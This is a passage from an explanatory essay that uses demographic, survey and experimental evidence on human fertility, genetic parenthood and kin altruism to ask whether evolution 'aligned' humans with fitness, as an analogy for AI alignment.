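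To compare lineages at different stages, they gave each cohort member a single score. For every living descendant, they estimated how many more children that person would have at the Swedish rates of 2009, and multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member. A grandson who could expect 1.6 more children added 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. A daughter of 65 added nothing herself, although her children and grandchildren might add a lot. The score is the sum of these contributions, and it estimates how often living descendants will pass on the cohort member's genes.

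Goodman and colleagues found that the score rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children, for people from high-status and low-status homes alike. If a small family were the best strategy, the score would have peaked at a moderate number of children and then declined, but it did not even flatten at the top of the range. The average cohort member had 1.7 children (2.3 among those who had any), far fewer than the number that would have maximized the score. The number of children someone had was a good predictor of long-run success, with a correlation of 0.84, and the number of grandchildren was a better one, at 0.97.

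Growing up in a large family was a disadvantage in schooling and income. Cohort members from families of seven or more children had school marks a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families of one or two, and incomes a fifth of a standard deviation lower. They were also much less likely to go to university. The advantage of a small family was greatest when the parents already had high status. A small advantage persisted among the original parents' great-grandchildren, but the size of the original family explained only 0.3% of the variation in their education, compared with 2.0% among the children. The extra schooling and income did not lead to more descendants.

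Because the study is observational, we can't be sure what would have happened if the same people had had more or fewer children. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder warn that such studies tend to underestimate trade-offs. Richer or healthier people can have more children and also provide better for each one, which makes it look as if having more children doesn't disadvantage any of them. Researchers who study birds can get around this problem by moving chicks between nests, but they can't do the same with human families. Children from big families may also prefer to have big families themselves, which would hide some of the harm done by having to share their parents' resources.

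Someone without children scores zero, so a straight line means that parents of four score about twice as high as parents of two. Having two children would be the better choice only if more than half of the larger families' success came from advantages they had anyway. That seems unlikely, especially since the line looks much the same within each broad status group. Sweden's welfare state is a more serious limit on the result, because a fifth child might harm the other four more where parents must pay for doctors and schools themselves.

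No finite set of records can rule out that small families eventually increase fitness, whether in the sixth generation or in some future famine that only the rich survive. But the theory requires richer descendants to have more children at some point, and in Uppsala the great-grandchildren of high-status parents had had fewer children by 2009. Much of that gap was due to timing, because high-status families had their children later.

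Records from earlier populations also give little support to the idea that people have small families in order to leave more descendants. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found that high fertility often lowers each child's chance of survival. Yet in every study they reviewed except one, women with more births still had more surviving children. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) found a trade-off only among landless women in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland. Landowners' wives who had more children also had more grandchildren.

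Competition between siblings matters most where there is property to inherit. In parts of rural Ethiopia where sons inherited land, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children. Among families whose land the government had redistributed, the number of siblings made little difference. Yet parents in societies with inherited property have usually favoured one heir rather than had fewer children. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder therefore think that limiting births to raise each child's standing may be new, and not just an old strategy carried too far. They add that a theory about investing in children does not easily explain why some people have none. Those people may be investing in their own education and careers instead.

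### What wealth buys now

Before the modern fall in fertility, rich and powerful men usually had more children than other men. The extreme case in the textbooks is Moulay Ismail, sultan of Morocco from 1672 to 1727, who supposedly fathered 888. Historians and biologists have doubted the number, so in 2014 Elisabeth Oberzaucher and Karl Grammer simulated whether he could have had 600 sons in 32 years, as a 1704 report claimed. They concluded that he could, with a far smaller harem than he reportedly kept. His success also reduced other men's, since the women in the harem could have no children with anyone else.

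In 1986 Daniel Vining pointed out that today's rich do not have the largest families, as they would if people still turned resources into descendants in the old way. Liu and Lummaa (2013) credit this challenge with drawing evolutionary biologists to the subject. Later work has complicated the picture, mainly because status affects men and women differently.

In the Uppsala cohort, people from high-status homes had more children than those from low-status homes. This difference was largest among men, mostly because many poor men had no children, and it disappeared in the next generation. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers, which removes much of the influence of family background. Men in the lowest category of test scores at military conscription had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest category had 0.14 more. These results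 suggest that the traits that help a man succeed in Sweden do not reduce his fertility and may raise it a little, although test scores are not the same as wealth.

*Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that women in a Chilean sample had 2.7 children on average, and that those in higher social positions had fewer. Lawson and Mace (2010), in *Optimizing Modern Family Size*, found a possible reason in how mothers perceived the economic cost of children. Poorer and less educated mothers perceived the largest cost in going from one child to two, while wealthy and well-educated mothers perceived the largest cost for each child after that. Wealthy parents could afford more children if they raised them as their great-grandparents did, but they expect to spend much more on each child.

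Little of the old link between male status and reproduction therefore survives. Swedish men with the highest and lowest test scores differ by less than one child on average. Hardly any billionaires try to have a hundred children, though they could support that many more easily than a sultan could.

### Selection has not stopped

Differences in family size are a form of natural selection if genes contribute to them. Goodman and colleagues note that studies of both traditional and modern populations consistently find selection for having a first child earlier. They also cite a study that found selection for lower cholesterol, lower blood pressure and shorter height among modern American women. These studies rely on counts of children. The Swedish result supports this method, although the Swedish data contain no genetic information.

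In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues reported on about 110,000 people in Iceland. People with more of the gene variants associated with long schooling had fewer children and had them later, even compared with people who had spent equally long in education. The average score for these variants fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade across cohorts born between 1910 and 1990, which is fast for evolution but too slow for anyone to notice in their lifetime.

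Selection might undo the fall in fertility by the same route. If two of ten women have no children, two have one, three have two, two have three and one has six, they average two children each. But most of the next generation comes from the larger families, and the average child has a mother with 3.4 children. If children inherit a tenth of their parents' difference from the average (an illustrative figure, which assumes that fathers differ as much as mothers), the next generation will have about 0.14 more children each, other things being equal.

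Other things have not been equal, because world fertility has fallen by more than one child per woman since 1990, in little more than a generation. An upward push of 0.14 would be hard to detect during such a fast decline. Most of Europe has had only about five generations since its fertility began to fall, and the pill has existed for two or three.

Culture can change fertility faster than genetic evolution can. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who farm, marry young and have large families, grew from roughly 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 today, doubling about every twenty years. If they and similar groups kept growing this way and their children kept staying in the community, they would eventually reverse the decline in fertility wherever they live. This growth need not depend on genetic differences. Even where daughters resemble their mothers in family size, the cause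 may be social. *Matrilineal Fertility Inheritance Detected in Hunter–Gatherer Populations* finds signs of such resemblance in genetic family trees and suggests that women from large families may have more relatives to help raise their children.

Suppose that because of selection, nearly everybody alive in 2400 descends from people who had large families. This would reassure someone who worries that humanity will die out, but it would not show that people today are aligned with the objective that shaped them. Selection would have changed who is alive without changing the aims of a woman who chose in 2026 to have no children.

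The descendants might not care about fitness either. They might love babies, obey a religious rule against contraception or be careless with pills. Each of these is another proxy for fitness that would spread their genes as long as conditions stayed the same. Later correction by selection also doesn't prove that a species is aligned now. If it did, no surviving species could ever be misaligned, because selection would always be removing the members whose behavior lowered their fitness. Likewise, replacing a faulty AI system with a better one doesn't change what the faulty one was trying to do.

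### Motive, culture and cost

Birth records count children but don't record why people had them. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finland, describes the first great decline in fertility as a shift from more than five children per mother to fewer than three. This decline doesn't establish that mothers used to want five children and now want two. A couple who wanted sex, and who looked after whatever babies came, would have had five or more without wanting any particular number. Their great-grandchildren could have the same desires and have two. A fall in births can therefore show that a drive no longer has its old effect without showing whether the drive itself has changed.

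Some of the recent decline is in unplanned births. American teenage birth rates have dropped by more than 70% since 2007. In *US fertility rate dropped to another record low in 2025* (McPhillips, Wallace and Luhby, 2026), UCLA epidemiologist Alison Gemmill says that women now have more control over their reproductive lives and fewer unintended pregnancies. A sixteen-year-old who avoids a pregnancy passes on fewer genes, at least for now. But if she has two children at 30, as she had always hoped to, it would be odd to say she had abandoned the goal of having a family.

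Others have fewer children than they would like. Sigal Klipstein, a fertility specialist in Chicago, told the same reporters that patients rarely ask to freeze their eggs to concentrate on work, and that most want children but have not found the right partner. Fertility patients are not a random sample, so surveys are needed to find out how many children people in general say they want. But in the registers, a woman who tries for a child at 41 and fails looks the same as one who never wanted any.

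Culture also makes it harder to infer human motives from family size. Parents copy prestigious people around them, so a whole region can move from five children per couple to two without each couple weighing the decision. The region's small families may then all follow from one norm, in which case they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence about motives. People with much the same inherited drives follow a different norm in other centuries or among the Amish.

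Small families are usually explained by cost, and a couple who can't feed a third child are not departing from fitness by stopping at two. But in twentieth-century Sweden nearly all children survived, and those from large families went on to have at least as many children as those from small ones. An extra child instead threatened its siblings' school marks, degrees and incomes. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder point out that selection should favour parents who readily sacrifice their own well-being, and that of any one child, whenever doing so leaves more descendants in the long run. Swedish parents mostly did not make that trade. We can't tell from the registers whether they held back out of love for the children they had, fear of losing social status or a wish for more sleep.

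## Surveys and experiments on genetic parenthood and kin

Researchers can learn more about people's motives from surveys and experiments than from birth registers. They can ask people how many children they want, offer fertility patients a choice between a genetic child and an unrelated one, or pay students to endure pain for their cousins. Some of this evidence comes from imaginary choices, and people may choose differently when the choice is real.

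### How many children people want

The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), the UN's agency for sexual and reproductive health, surveyed about 14,000 adults in 14 countries for its 2025 report. According to UNFPA's *The fertility fallacy* (2025), most people wanted two or more children, but around one in five did not expect to have the number they wanted. PARI's *State of World Population 2025* (2025), a summary on an Indian journalism site, reports that 11% expected fewer children than they wanted and 7% expected more. If each person in the first group had one child too few and each in the second had one too many, people would average only 0.04 fewer children than they wanted.

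UNFPA followed this with a much larger survey of more than 108,000 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. Its report, *Lives, Choices and Futures* (2026), gives two children as the most common ideal in five of seven regional groupings. According to the report, the respondents all had internet access and do not represent their countries as a whole. Xinhua's *Young people face growing barriers to financial independence, family life* (2026) reports that 91% wanted at least one child, so at most 9% wanted none. About a quarter of those aged 35 to 39 had fewer children than they wanted. If each was one child short, the gap would average about 0.25 children per person, although some still had time to close it.

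Among childless people aged 35 to 39, 79% of the men and 72% of the women still wanted to become parents, according to UNFPA's *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting* (2026).

These answers count against the idea that children were only ever a side effect of sex. If that were true, most people with access to contraception would want no children. The answers don't fit a wish to leave as many descendants as possible either. Someone who wants two children and has two is satisfied, but falls far short of natural fertility. Most of the shortfall from natural fertility comes from how few children people want, and having fewer than they want adds a fraction of a child to it.

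Respondents cited financial insecurity more often than any other obstacle to having children (72%). They probably mean that they can't afford to raise children the way they think children should be raised, as Kaplan and colleagues' theory of parental investment would predict. They can't all mean that they would be unable to keep a child alive, since fertility is highest in very poor countries. When UNFPA asked why people become parents, 80% said the joy of parenthood was a key factor.

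### What infertile patients prefer

Most couples who want a child have one who is genetically theirs without having to think about it, but infertile couples may have to decide how much the genetic link matters to them.

For *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women*, Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues (2017) sent questionnaires to both partners in 201 heterosexual couples who had just had their first consultation at one of two Belgian fertility clinics. The 104 women and 91 men who replied chose one of four answers about their own genetic link to a future child, then answered the same question about their partner's link.

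| How important is the genetic link? | Women, own link | Men, own link | Women, partner's link | Men, partner's link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucial: would want only such a child | 30% | 42% | 36% | 51% |
| Important: probably would not want another | 32% | 31% | 32% | 26% |
| Preferable, but would consider another | 36% | 26% | 30% | 22% |
| Not important | 3% | 1% | 3% | 1% |

Nearly everyone preferred a genetic child. This seems at first to support the view that people have largely kept the objective that shaped them, since they care about the genetic link itself and not just about having a baby to look after.

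The reasons they gave support that view less. Hendriks and colleagues asked how much 30 possible motives mattered, combined them into 11 groups and scored each group from 0 to 10, where 3.33 means "slightly important" and 6.67 means "important". The group about experiencing a natural process, which includes wanting to conceive through sex with one's partner and to have a child who represents the union of the two, scored highest at 6.1. The group about passing on one's genes scored 3.5, below avoiding legal uncertainty and interference from a donor (4.4) and protecting the relationship (4.3). The genes group also includes wanting to recognize oneself in the child and to know that one is fertile, so its score doesn't measure only the wish to pass on genes.

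Both men and women also cared more about their partner's genetic link to the child than about their own. This is a strange priority for someone who wants to spread their genes, because a woman passes on half her genes to her child whether the father is her husband or a donor. Her husband's link could affect her fitness only indirectly, if he would take better care of a child he had fathered. The preference is easier to explain as a wish to have a baby together.

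Only 49% of the people contacted replied, and about 95% of respondents had no reason to think they couldn't have a genetic child. Most were therefore expressing a preference they expected to satisfy. Women who doubted they could have a genetic child attached less importance to their own genetic link. People without a university degree attached more importance to it, and after adjusting for education the researchers found no remaining difference between men and women.

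### What patients would give up for the genetic link

A preference can be nearly universal but weak enough that people give it up when something else is at stake. *The relative importance of genetic parenthood* (2019) reports a test of this in a discrete choice experiment with 173 Dutch and Belgian patients who had severe infertility. The patients chose between hypothetical treatments that differed in cost, pregnancy rate, risks to mother and child, whether they cured the infertility, and whether the child would be genetically the patient's own. Researchers infer from such choices how much of one feature people would trade for another.

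The chance of having a genetic child had no detectable effect on which treatment patients preferred. The researchers estimated that patients would give up the genetic link to save €3,500, or for an 18% higher pregnancy rate, or for a 3.6% reduction in the risk to the child's health. These estimates must be imprecise, because the value patients placed on the genetic link was not distinguishable from zero.

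These patients were apparently willing to give up genetic parenthood for a better chance of being parents. Someone who cared only about fitness would refuse that trade at any pregnancy rate, because an unrelated child adds nothing to fitness and takes years of care. A higher chance of having such a child would only make the treatment worse.

The two studies are compatible. The first asked people near the start of treatment what they would like, without requiring a trade-off, while the second asked people with severe infertility to choose between things they wanted. Nearly all patients may prefer a genetic link when they don't have to sacrifice anything for it, though many would give it up to have a baby.

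The treatment people choose looks more like evidence of a strong preference for genetic children. In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body, usually costs more than $10,000 a cycle in the United States, and many cycles fail. *'Genes versus children'* describes couples with poor chances who repeatedly go through invasive and stressful treatment with their own eggs and sperm, without considering donation or adoption, which might be more likely to make them parents. Hendriks and colleagues report that under 10% of treatment cycles use donor eggs or sperm.

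However, some of this persistence comes from the way clinics work. Donors are scarce, and doctors have tended to treat donor eggs and sperm as a last resort because they assume that every couple wants a genetic child. *Driving factors in treatment decision-making of patients seeking medical assistance for infertility*, a review of choice experiments, also suggests that women are willing to accept a considerable burden before they begin treatment but may find it harder than they expected. Psychological strain is a common reason for giving up. Couples who try a fourth cycle of IVF may therefore be continuing out of hope and momentum as much as a settled wish for a genetic child.

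### Adoption

Attitudes to adoption vary so much that it is hard to infer a single human preference from them. In *Barriers of child adoption in infertile couples*, 82% of 240 Iranian participants said they were unwilling to adopt. But most of the couples did not know what child adoption meant, so many were rejecting something they misunderstood. In another Iranian study, *Factors associated with adoption acceptance rate*, 36% of the men and 43.5% of the women in 200 infertile couples were content with adoption as an alternative to treatment.

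*A survey of public attitudes toward uterus transplantation, surrogacy, and adoption* compared three options for couples in which the woman has no working uterus. Two of them, a uterus transplant and gestational surrogacy, in which another woman carries the couple's embryo, allow the couple to have a genetic child. Of the 1,600 people surveyed in Japan, 8.2% would want to adopt, 4.3% would want a transplant and 4.1% would want a surrogate. Adoption also had the fewest firm refusals. These results show that other concerns easily outweigh the genetic link when people consider the question in the abstract. They don't show that the Japanese are indifferent to genes, because a transplant requires major surgery and surrogacy places a heavy burden on another woman.

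Students at the University of Ottawa gave similar answers when researchers asked what they would do if they were infertile. In *A qualitative study of Ottawa university students' awareness, knowledge and perceptions*, 25 of the 39 students who strongly wanted children mentioned adoption, and 19 mentioned IVF. They liked the idea of helping a child who needed a home, and some feared side effects from medication. But they might well choose differently after years of trying to conceive, which few nineteen-year-olds have experienced.

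### Sperm donation as a test

Fertility treatment and adoption both give people a child to raise, so neither can fully separate a wish for genetic offspring from a wish to raise a family. Sperm donation can, because the donor has genetic children without having to raise them.

Dynomight argues that sperm donation spreads genes far more effectively than any other reproductive strategy, and that if any genes dispose people to donate, selection for them must now be enormous. Yet the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says people compete far harder for promotions and places at prestigious universities than for the chance to donate. Sperm banks pay donors, although people who maximized genetic fitness would pay to donate.

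One possible reason so few men donate is that many have probably never thought of a sperm bank as a way to gain descendants, even though most adults know that sperm banks exist. This suggests that they don't pursue descendants the way people pursue money or status, because people who want those look hard for ways to get them.

Legal limits do little to explain why most men don't donate sperm. CBS News' *Sperm donor father of at least 550 kids banned from donating* reports that Dutch guidelines allow a donor at most 25 children with 12 mothers. A man who stopped at that limit would still have more than twelve times as many children as a father of two. To gain as much fitness by helping his sister, he would have to enable her to raise 50 extra children, because a niece or nephew is only half as closely related to him as his own child. Low demand doesn't explain it either, because clinics are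 short of donors. Banks do reject many applicants, so more men are willing to donate than actually do, but most men never apply.

The burden of donating explains why so few women donate eggs better than it explains why so few men donate sperm. An egg donor takes hormone injections for a week or two and then has a minor operation, which might deter someone who would quite like more genetic children. A sperm donor gives up some time, has medical tests and may one day hear from adult children he has never met. He may also think it wrong to father children he won't look after, or know that his wife would hate it. These serious concerns could easily outweigh a weak wish for more genetic children, but they could hardly outweigh a strong one in nearly every man, since people make much greater sacrifices for a career.

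The remaining explanation is that hardly anyone strongly wants genetic descendants as such. Sperm donors commonly mention helping childless people or earning some money, though some mention leaving descendants. In the same countries, some couples spend thousands on fertility treatment to have one genetic child, while sperm banks pay healthy men to have several. The couples will raise their child and the donors won't, which suggests that people mostly value having a family, and that the genetic link is one of the things that make it feel like their own.

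dynomight also gives the case for discounting the test. Donation is an oddity with no ancestral counterpart, and on this view birth rates are falling mainly because people don't care enough about parenting. But the novelty is what makes the test useful. Someone who wanted genetic descendants would see the point of a sperm bank at once, whereas proxies that evolved before sperm banks give a man no reason to visit one.

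### The donor with at least 550 children

A few men do father large numbers of children through sperm donation. In April 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a 41-year-old Dutch musician to stop donating, in a case brought by the parents of a donor-conceived child and a foundation representing other parents. DW reports that the court found he had fathered at least 550 children.

He began donating in 2007, according to The Washington Times (2023). Dutch News' *Dutch sperm donor who may have fathered 550 kids* (2023) reports that by 2017 he had fathered at least 102 children through ten Dutch clinics, and the Dutch gynaecologists' association had warned about him. The Netherlands had no central register of donors, so a man could reach the limit at one clinic and start again at the next. From 2015 to 2018 he also used Cryos, a Danish sperm bank that had no such limit and sent sperm to private addresses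 abroad. The court found that he had misled prospective parents about how many children he already had. He faces a fine of up to €100,000 if he donates again.

The case shows how much reproduction was available to an ordinary man without a harem or a fortune. His motive is less clear. He claimed that since 2019 he had responded only to parents who approached him, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Dutch court orders sperm donor to request clinics destroy sperm*. But men who simply want to help childless couples do not usually deceive them. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that some people who try to pass on their genes as much as possible are really trying to beat the competition, and would compete just as keenly over something else. It allows that a handful may truly care about their genes. Even if he was one of them, almost nobody else does what he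 did.

### Pain and money for relatives

Most of what people do for their genes, in Hamilton's sense, is help relatives who already exist. Evidence from many parts of life shows that people favour close relatives. Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, cite research on farming societies in which relatives were twice as likely to cooperate as non-relatives. They also cite a 1987 study of wills, by Smith, Kish and Crawford, in which people left shares of their estates broadly in proportion to relatedness. *Going That Extra Mile* reports that people travel further to see close relatives than distant ones.

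These patterns have too many possible causes to show much about Hamilton's rule. A woman who leaves her house to her son is following custom as well as favouring a close relative, and she has probably known him all his life. *Family ties* points out that favouring kin is not by itself evidence of kin selection, because the rule also depends on costs and benefits.

Madsen and colleagues therefore had people endure actual pain to earn money for themselves or a relative. Participants sat against a wall with their thighs horizontal and no chair beneath them. The position becomes increasingly painful, especially after about 100 seconds. The longer a participant held it, the more money went to a recipient the researchers had named beforehand. On different days the recipient was the participant, a parent or sibling (*r* = 0.5), a grandparent, aunt, uncle, niece or nephew (*r* = 0.25), or a cousin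 (*r* = 0.125). None of these relatives lived with the participant, and the researchers posted each of them a cheque.

The first experiment involved 24 Oxford students and paid 40 pence for every 20 seconds they held the position. They generally held it longer for closer relatives. After removing stable differences between students, the recipient's identity accounted for 28% of the remaining variation in times. But students held on no longer for relatives with a relatedness of 0.25 than for cousins, and the men held on longer for cousins. The difference between parents or siblings and the next group was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. It would have narrowly missed significance with the usual two-sided test.

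In the second experiment, 40 London students earned 70 pence per 20 seconds, and the researchers added a best friend and a children's charity as recipients. The recipient's identity accounted for 22% of the remaining variation. This time the students endured about as much pain for a parent or sibling as for themselves, although the rule gives such relatives only half the weight. Madsen and colleagues also ran the experiment with Zulu participants in South Africa. People in both cultures did more for closer kin, but their effort did not rise in exact proportion to relatedness.

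Madsen and colleagues' design could not test Hamilton's rule exactly, because the rule specifies the largest sacrifice worth making for a given benefit, and in their experiment the pain and the reward increased together. Levy and Lo (2022) make this criticism in *Hamilton's rule in economic decision-making* and describe the link that Madsen and colleagues found as not very strong. They also note that surprisingly few researchers had tested the rule directly in humans.

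Levy and Lo asked 256 people at MIT and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem for the most they would pay to have the researchers give someone else $50 (at MIT) or 100 shekels (in Jerusalem). The money was real, and the procedure gave participants a reason to state their true maximum. If money stands in for fitness, a person who follows Hamilton's rule will pay up to $25 for a sibling to receive $50, up to $6.25 for a cousin and nothing for a stranger.

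Average payments for the different kinds of relative came very close to the rule's predictions, with an *R*² of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The clearest exception was identical twins, who share all their genes. The rule implies that people should value a dollar for their twin as much as a dollar for themselves, but participants paid well below that. Participants also said how great a risk of death they would accept to save each relative. Here they mostly claimed to be more altruistic than the rule requires, which Levy and Lo attribute to the fact that they did not have to act on their answers.

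Individual answers fit the rule less well than the averages did, and relatedness explained only 31% of the variation among them. In Levy and Lo's regression, a rise in relatedness from 0 to 1 increased the payment by 65% of the gift, while the rule predicts 100%. The figure fell to 46% when they also controlled for age, sex, years spent living together and whether the recipient was a favourite. Being a favourite rather than the least favourite relative of the same kind raised the payment by about 8% of the gift.

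Levy and Lo could not rule out that some participants had heard of Hamilton's rule and were applying it. Participants also knew they were paying for a "sibling" or a "cousin", and every culture has views about what people owe to each, so social norms may have influenced their answers. *Socially Enforced Nepotism* presents a model in which group members reward one another for being generous to relatives they share. In that model, people can evolve to give far more to distant kin than relatedness alone would justify. A student who pays $20 for her brother may be acting from love, a sense of duty or concern about what their mother would think.

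### Relatedness or the cues for it

*Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* reviews the cues that animals use to recognize kin, since they cannot see genes. These cues include appearance, smell, a shared home and early contact, and humans use several of them. People can recognize kin from physical cues better than chance, and researchers have varied how much a stranger's face resembles a participant's own to test whether resemblance makes people kinder. Siblings are also more altruistic when one has seen their mother caring for the other as a newborn, which for most of human history was excellent evidence that the baby was a brother or sister.

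In ordinary families these cues and genetic relatedness go together, since most siblings grow up in the same home and most cousins do not. This makes it hard to tell which of the two matters from an experiment with siblings and cousins. Levy and Lo tried to separate them statistically and found no significant effect of how many years two people had lived together, but living together and relatedness overlap heavily in their data. Patchwork families allow a clearer comparison, because full siblings, half-siblings and stepsiblings may grow up together or apart. In these families, having lived together influenced relations between siblings more than genetic relatedness did.

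Care that follows cues requires no concern for genes, so when the cues don't match relatedness, it can miss genetic children or extend to unrelated ones. A sperm donor may feel nothing for his genetic children if he has never held them or lived with them. An adoptive mother may love a baby who has slept in her arms every night as much as any mother could, despite having no genetic tie to it.

Shared homes and familiar faces can't explain why the Belgian patients preferred a genetic child, because the child did not yet exist. Their preference was based on an idea of what makes a child one's own. About half of them thought they would need a genetic link to experience a child's love or the special bond between parent and child. *'Doing' kinship* reports interviews with heterosexual parents who had used a donor and could speak from experience. Most of them found genetics irrelevant to bonding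 with their children, though they had perhaps cared less about genetics than other couples to begin with. Most still wanted the same donor for all their children, so that the siblings would be fully related to one another.

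## How well the evolved drives carried over to modern life

An adoptive mother still has the drive to care for a child, but acting on it no longer increases her genetic fitness. If most of the human shortfall is of this kind, people still have roughly the motives selection gave them, and they fall short because those motives don't reliably increase fitness in modern life.

Dynomight makes this distinction by dividing selection into two steps. The first is to split fitness into sub-goals, such as eating, staying safe and finding a mate, which together lead to many descendants. The second is to instil those sub-goals so that people keep pursuing them. Either step can go wrong. If hospital managers who want healthy patients tell doctors to shorten waiting times, the doctors may obey by sending patients home too early, which is a failure of the first step, or ignore the instruction, which is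 a failure of the second. The two steps are only a way of describing the results of selection, which gives no instructions.

A single drive would not have been enough. Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) point out in *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* that a social animal has to find food, keep allies and often gain status before it can attract a mate, and that these problems need different and sometimes incompatible solutions. For example, rats and quail both learn to avoid a food that made them sick, but rats avoid its taste and quail its appearance, which suits how they feed, since rats search in the dark and quail by day.

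Dynomight admits that selection never favoured any sub-goal for its own sake. Genes that help someone make attractive people laugh don't spread if that person never reproduces. But if selection for fitness produced a reliable dislike of rotting smells, selecting directly for that dislike would presumably have worked at least as well. So a drive that people have kept is evidence that a selection process can instil drives, while a missing drive is only weak evidence that it can't, because that drive may never have mattered to fitness.

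Choosing the sub-goals after seeing what people do would also be cheating. Modern people very reliably watch short videos on their phones, but that shouldn't count as a success for selection. Dynomight considers only lasting goals that were closely tied to reproduction in the ancestral environment, and takes seven from Kenrick and colleagues' model.

### Seven invented scores

Dynomight scores each motive from zero, meaning modern people disregard it completely, to ten, meaning they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did.

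| Motive | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food, water and warmth | 9.5 | People still avoid starving and freezing, but many eat badly |
| Self-protection | 9 | People avoid violence but neglect risks such as traffic accidents |
| Affiliation | 6 | Most adults could make more friends but don't, partly because television is a substitute |
| Status | 10 | Interest has not declined and may have grown |
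| Finding a mate | 8 | Interest remains very high despite technological substitutes |
| Keeping a mate | 8 | Divorce has declined since the 1980s, but the ancestral rate is very uncertain |
| Parenting | 7 | Fertility is falling, but many people go to great lengths to have children |

The scores average 8.2. They are one blogger's impressions, as Dynomight says openly, and are not based on any measurement. Dynomight expects other people's scores to differ but thinks most people would agree that the drives have carried over rather well.

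The average is a poor summary even if we accept the scores. A species that had lost all interest in parenting but kept the other six scores would still average 7.2, though it would soon die out. If we treat the motives as stages on the way to leaving descendants and multiply the scores as fractions, the original seven scores give 23%. Neither the average nor the product measures anything real, but the gap between them shows how much the result depends on how we combine the scores.

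The choice of motives also biases the result upwards. Psychologists compile such lists largely by studying living people, so a drive that had faded since the Stone Age would probably be missing. Kenrick and colleagues linked each motive to a problem that ancestral humans faced, which reduces this bias but can't remove it.

Psychologists have measured nearly the same motives with a questionnaire. Ko, Pick and colleagues, in *Family Matters*, report answers from 7,296 people in 27 countries. In every country, people rated caring for relatives and keeping a partner above finding a new one. Even single people and American students cared more about their families than about finding a partner. (In a 2021 *Corrigendum*, the researchers reported coding errors in the Spanish data that affected some of the effect sizes.)

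*Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to 15,915 people. Its averages don't match Dynomight's ranking, in which status comes first and parenting second to last. In Chile, care for family averaged 5.57 and status 3.91 on the same scale, and care for family also averaged higher in Australia, China and Germany. But the questionnaire and the ranking measure different things. The questionnaire records how important people consider a motive today, and there are no answers from ancestral foragers to compare with theirs. Participants may also have been more willing to agree that they care about their families than that they care about their rank.

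Dynomight draws two opposite conclusions from the scores. The first is that selection instilled the sub-goals well but did a poor job of dividing fitness into them. For example, none of the seven motives gives people a reason to donate sperm or eggs. The second is that selection may not have failed at all. Birth control could have ended childbearing, but people still have babies deliberately, and some even choose between embryos based on their genes.

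Dynomight doubts the second conclusion mainly because culture deserves part of the credit. Parents who wanted children often raise their own children to want them too, and Dynomight would expect to want children less after growing up among people who found babies embarrassing. The first conclusion fits the surveys of desired family size better, because most people still want children but no sub-goal on the list makes them want as many as possible.

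### Status as an abstract goal

Dynomight's top score for status follows an argument by Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. What counts as high status varies enormously between cultures, and may be money, technical skill, military success or scientific citations. Yet people reliably learn what their own society admires and pursue it, sometimes through decades-long careers unlike anything in the ancestral environment. Condoms separated sex from reproduction, but Tyre sees no comparable break in the pursuit of status. This made him much less confident that selection had failed at alignment.

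Tyre later called the post badly written and restated his point more narrowly. He agrees that selection did not make people pursue fitness, but he disputes one explanation of why it didn't, which he believed in 2020. According to that explanation, selection can give people only desires for things close to the senses, such as sweetness or orgasm, and these desires are bound to stop promoting fitness when conditions change.

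Male sexual preferences fit this explanation well. Many men are attracted to smooth skin and long legs, which were signs of health and fertility, and a man who learns that a beautiful woman is infertile does not find her less beautiful. Tyre can't list similar cues for status. People compete for prestige on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. He concludes that selection can sometimes turn an abstract concept into a long-term goal that a person pursues with all their intelligence, though he does not conclude that alignment is easy.

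Tyre himself raised the objection that he might be defining the goal after the fact to match the outcome, since "status" may just be our name for the parts of ancestral status-seeking that survived. One reader added that grooming marks status in some other primate species, but learning this had not made the reader want more grooming. On this view, if human genes had produced slightly different desires, people would have called the object of those desires "status" instead.

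Another reader argued that Tyre was running together four properties of a motive:

- It depends on the person's model of the world and not just on sensations.
- The person plans deliberately for it, perhaps over years.
- It gives a single purpose to behaviour in many different settings.
- Its target has a definition that doesn't depend on observing what people pursue.

This reader thought Tyre's evidence concerns the first two, which are common. A couple who save for a house before having a baby show both. *Thou Art Godshatter* argues for proxies mainly in terms of the last two. The reader doubted that most people's desire for status has either. Biologists can define fitness from theory without asking what anyone wants, but nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people aim at it.

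Research supports the suspicion that status is several things. Kenrick and colleagues distinguish dominance, which rests on physical threat, from prestige, which people freely grant to those with useful skills or knowledge. People avoid a dominant person but try to get close to a prestigious one. A teenager who wants to be invited to a party and to win a chess tournament may likewise have two desires that are unconnected in her mind, although an observer would describe both as seeking status.

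Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's reward system might inform AI safety, proposes in *Social drives 2* that much of this behaviour comes from a mechanism he calls "Approval Reward". People feel pleasure when a friend, or someone they admire, seems to have good feelings about them, and displeasure when the feelings seem bad. Just imagining the other person's reaction produces a fainter version of the same reward, and Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day. In his account, Approval Reward leads people to want prestige, want to help, follow fashions and avoid blame. He doesn't think it explains everything about status, and *Social status part 2/2* adds a separate drive to feel feared.

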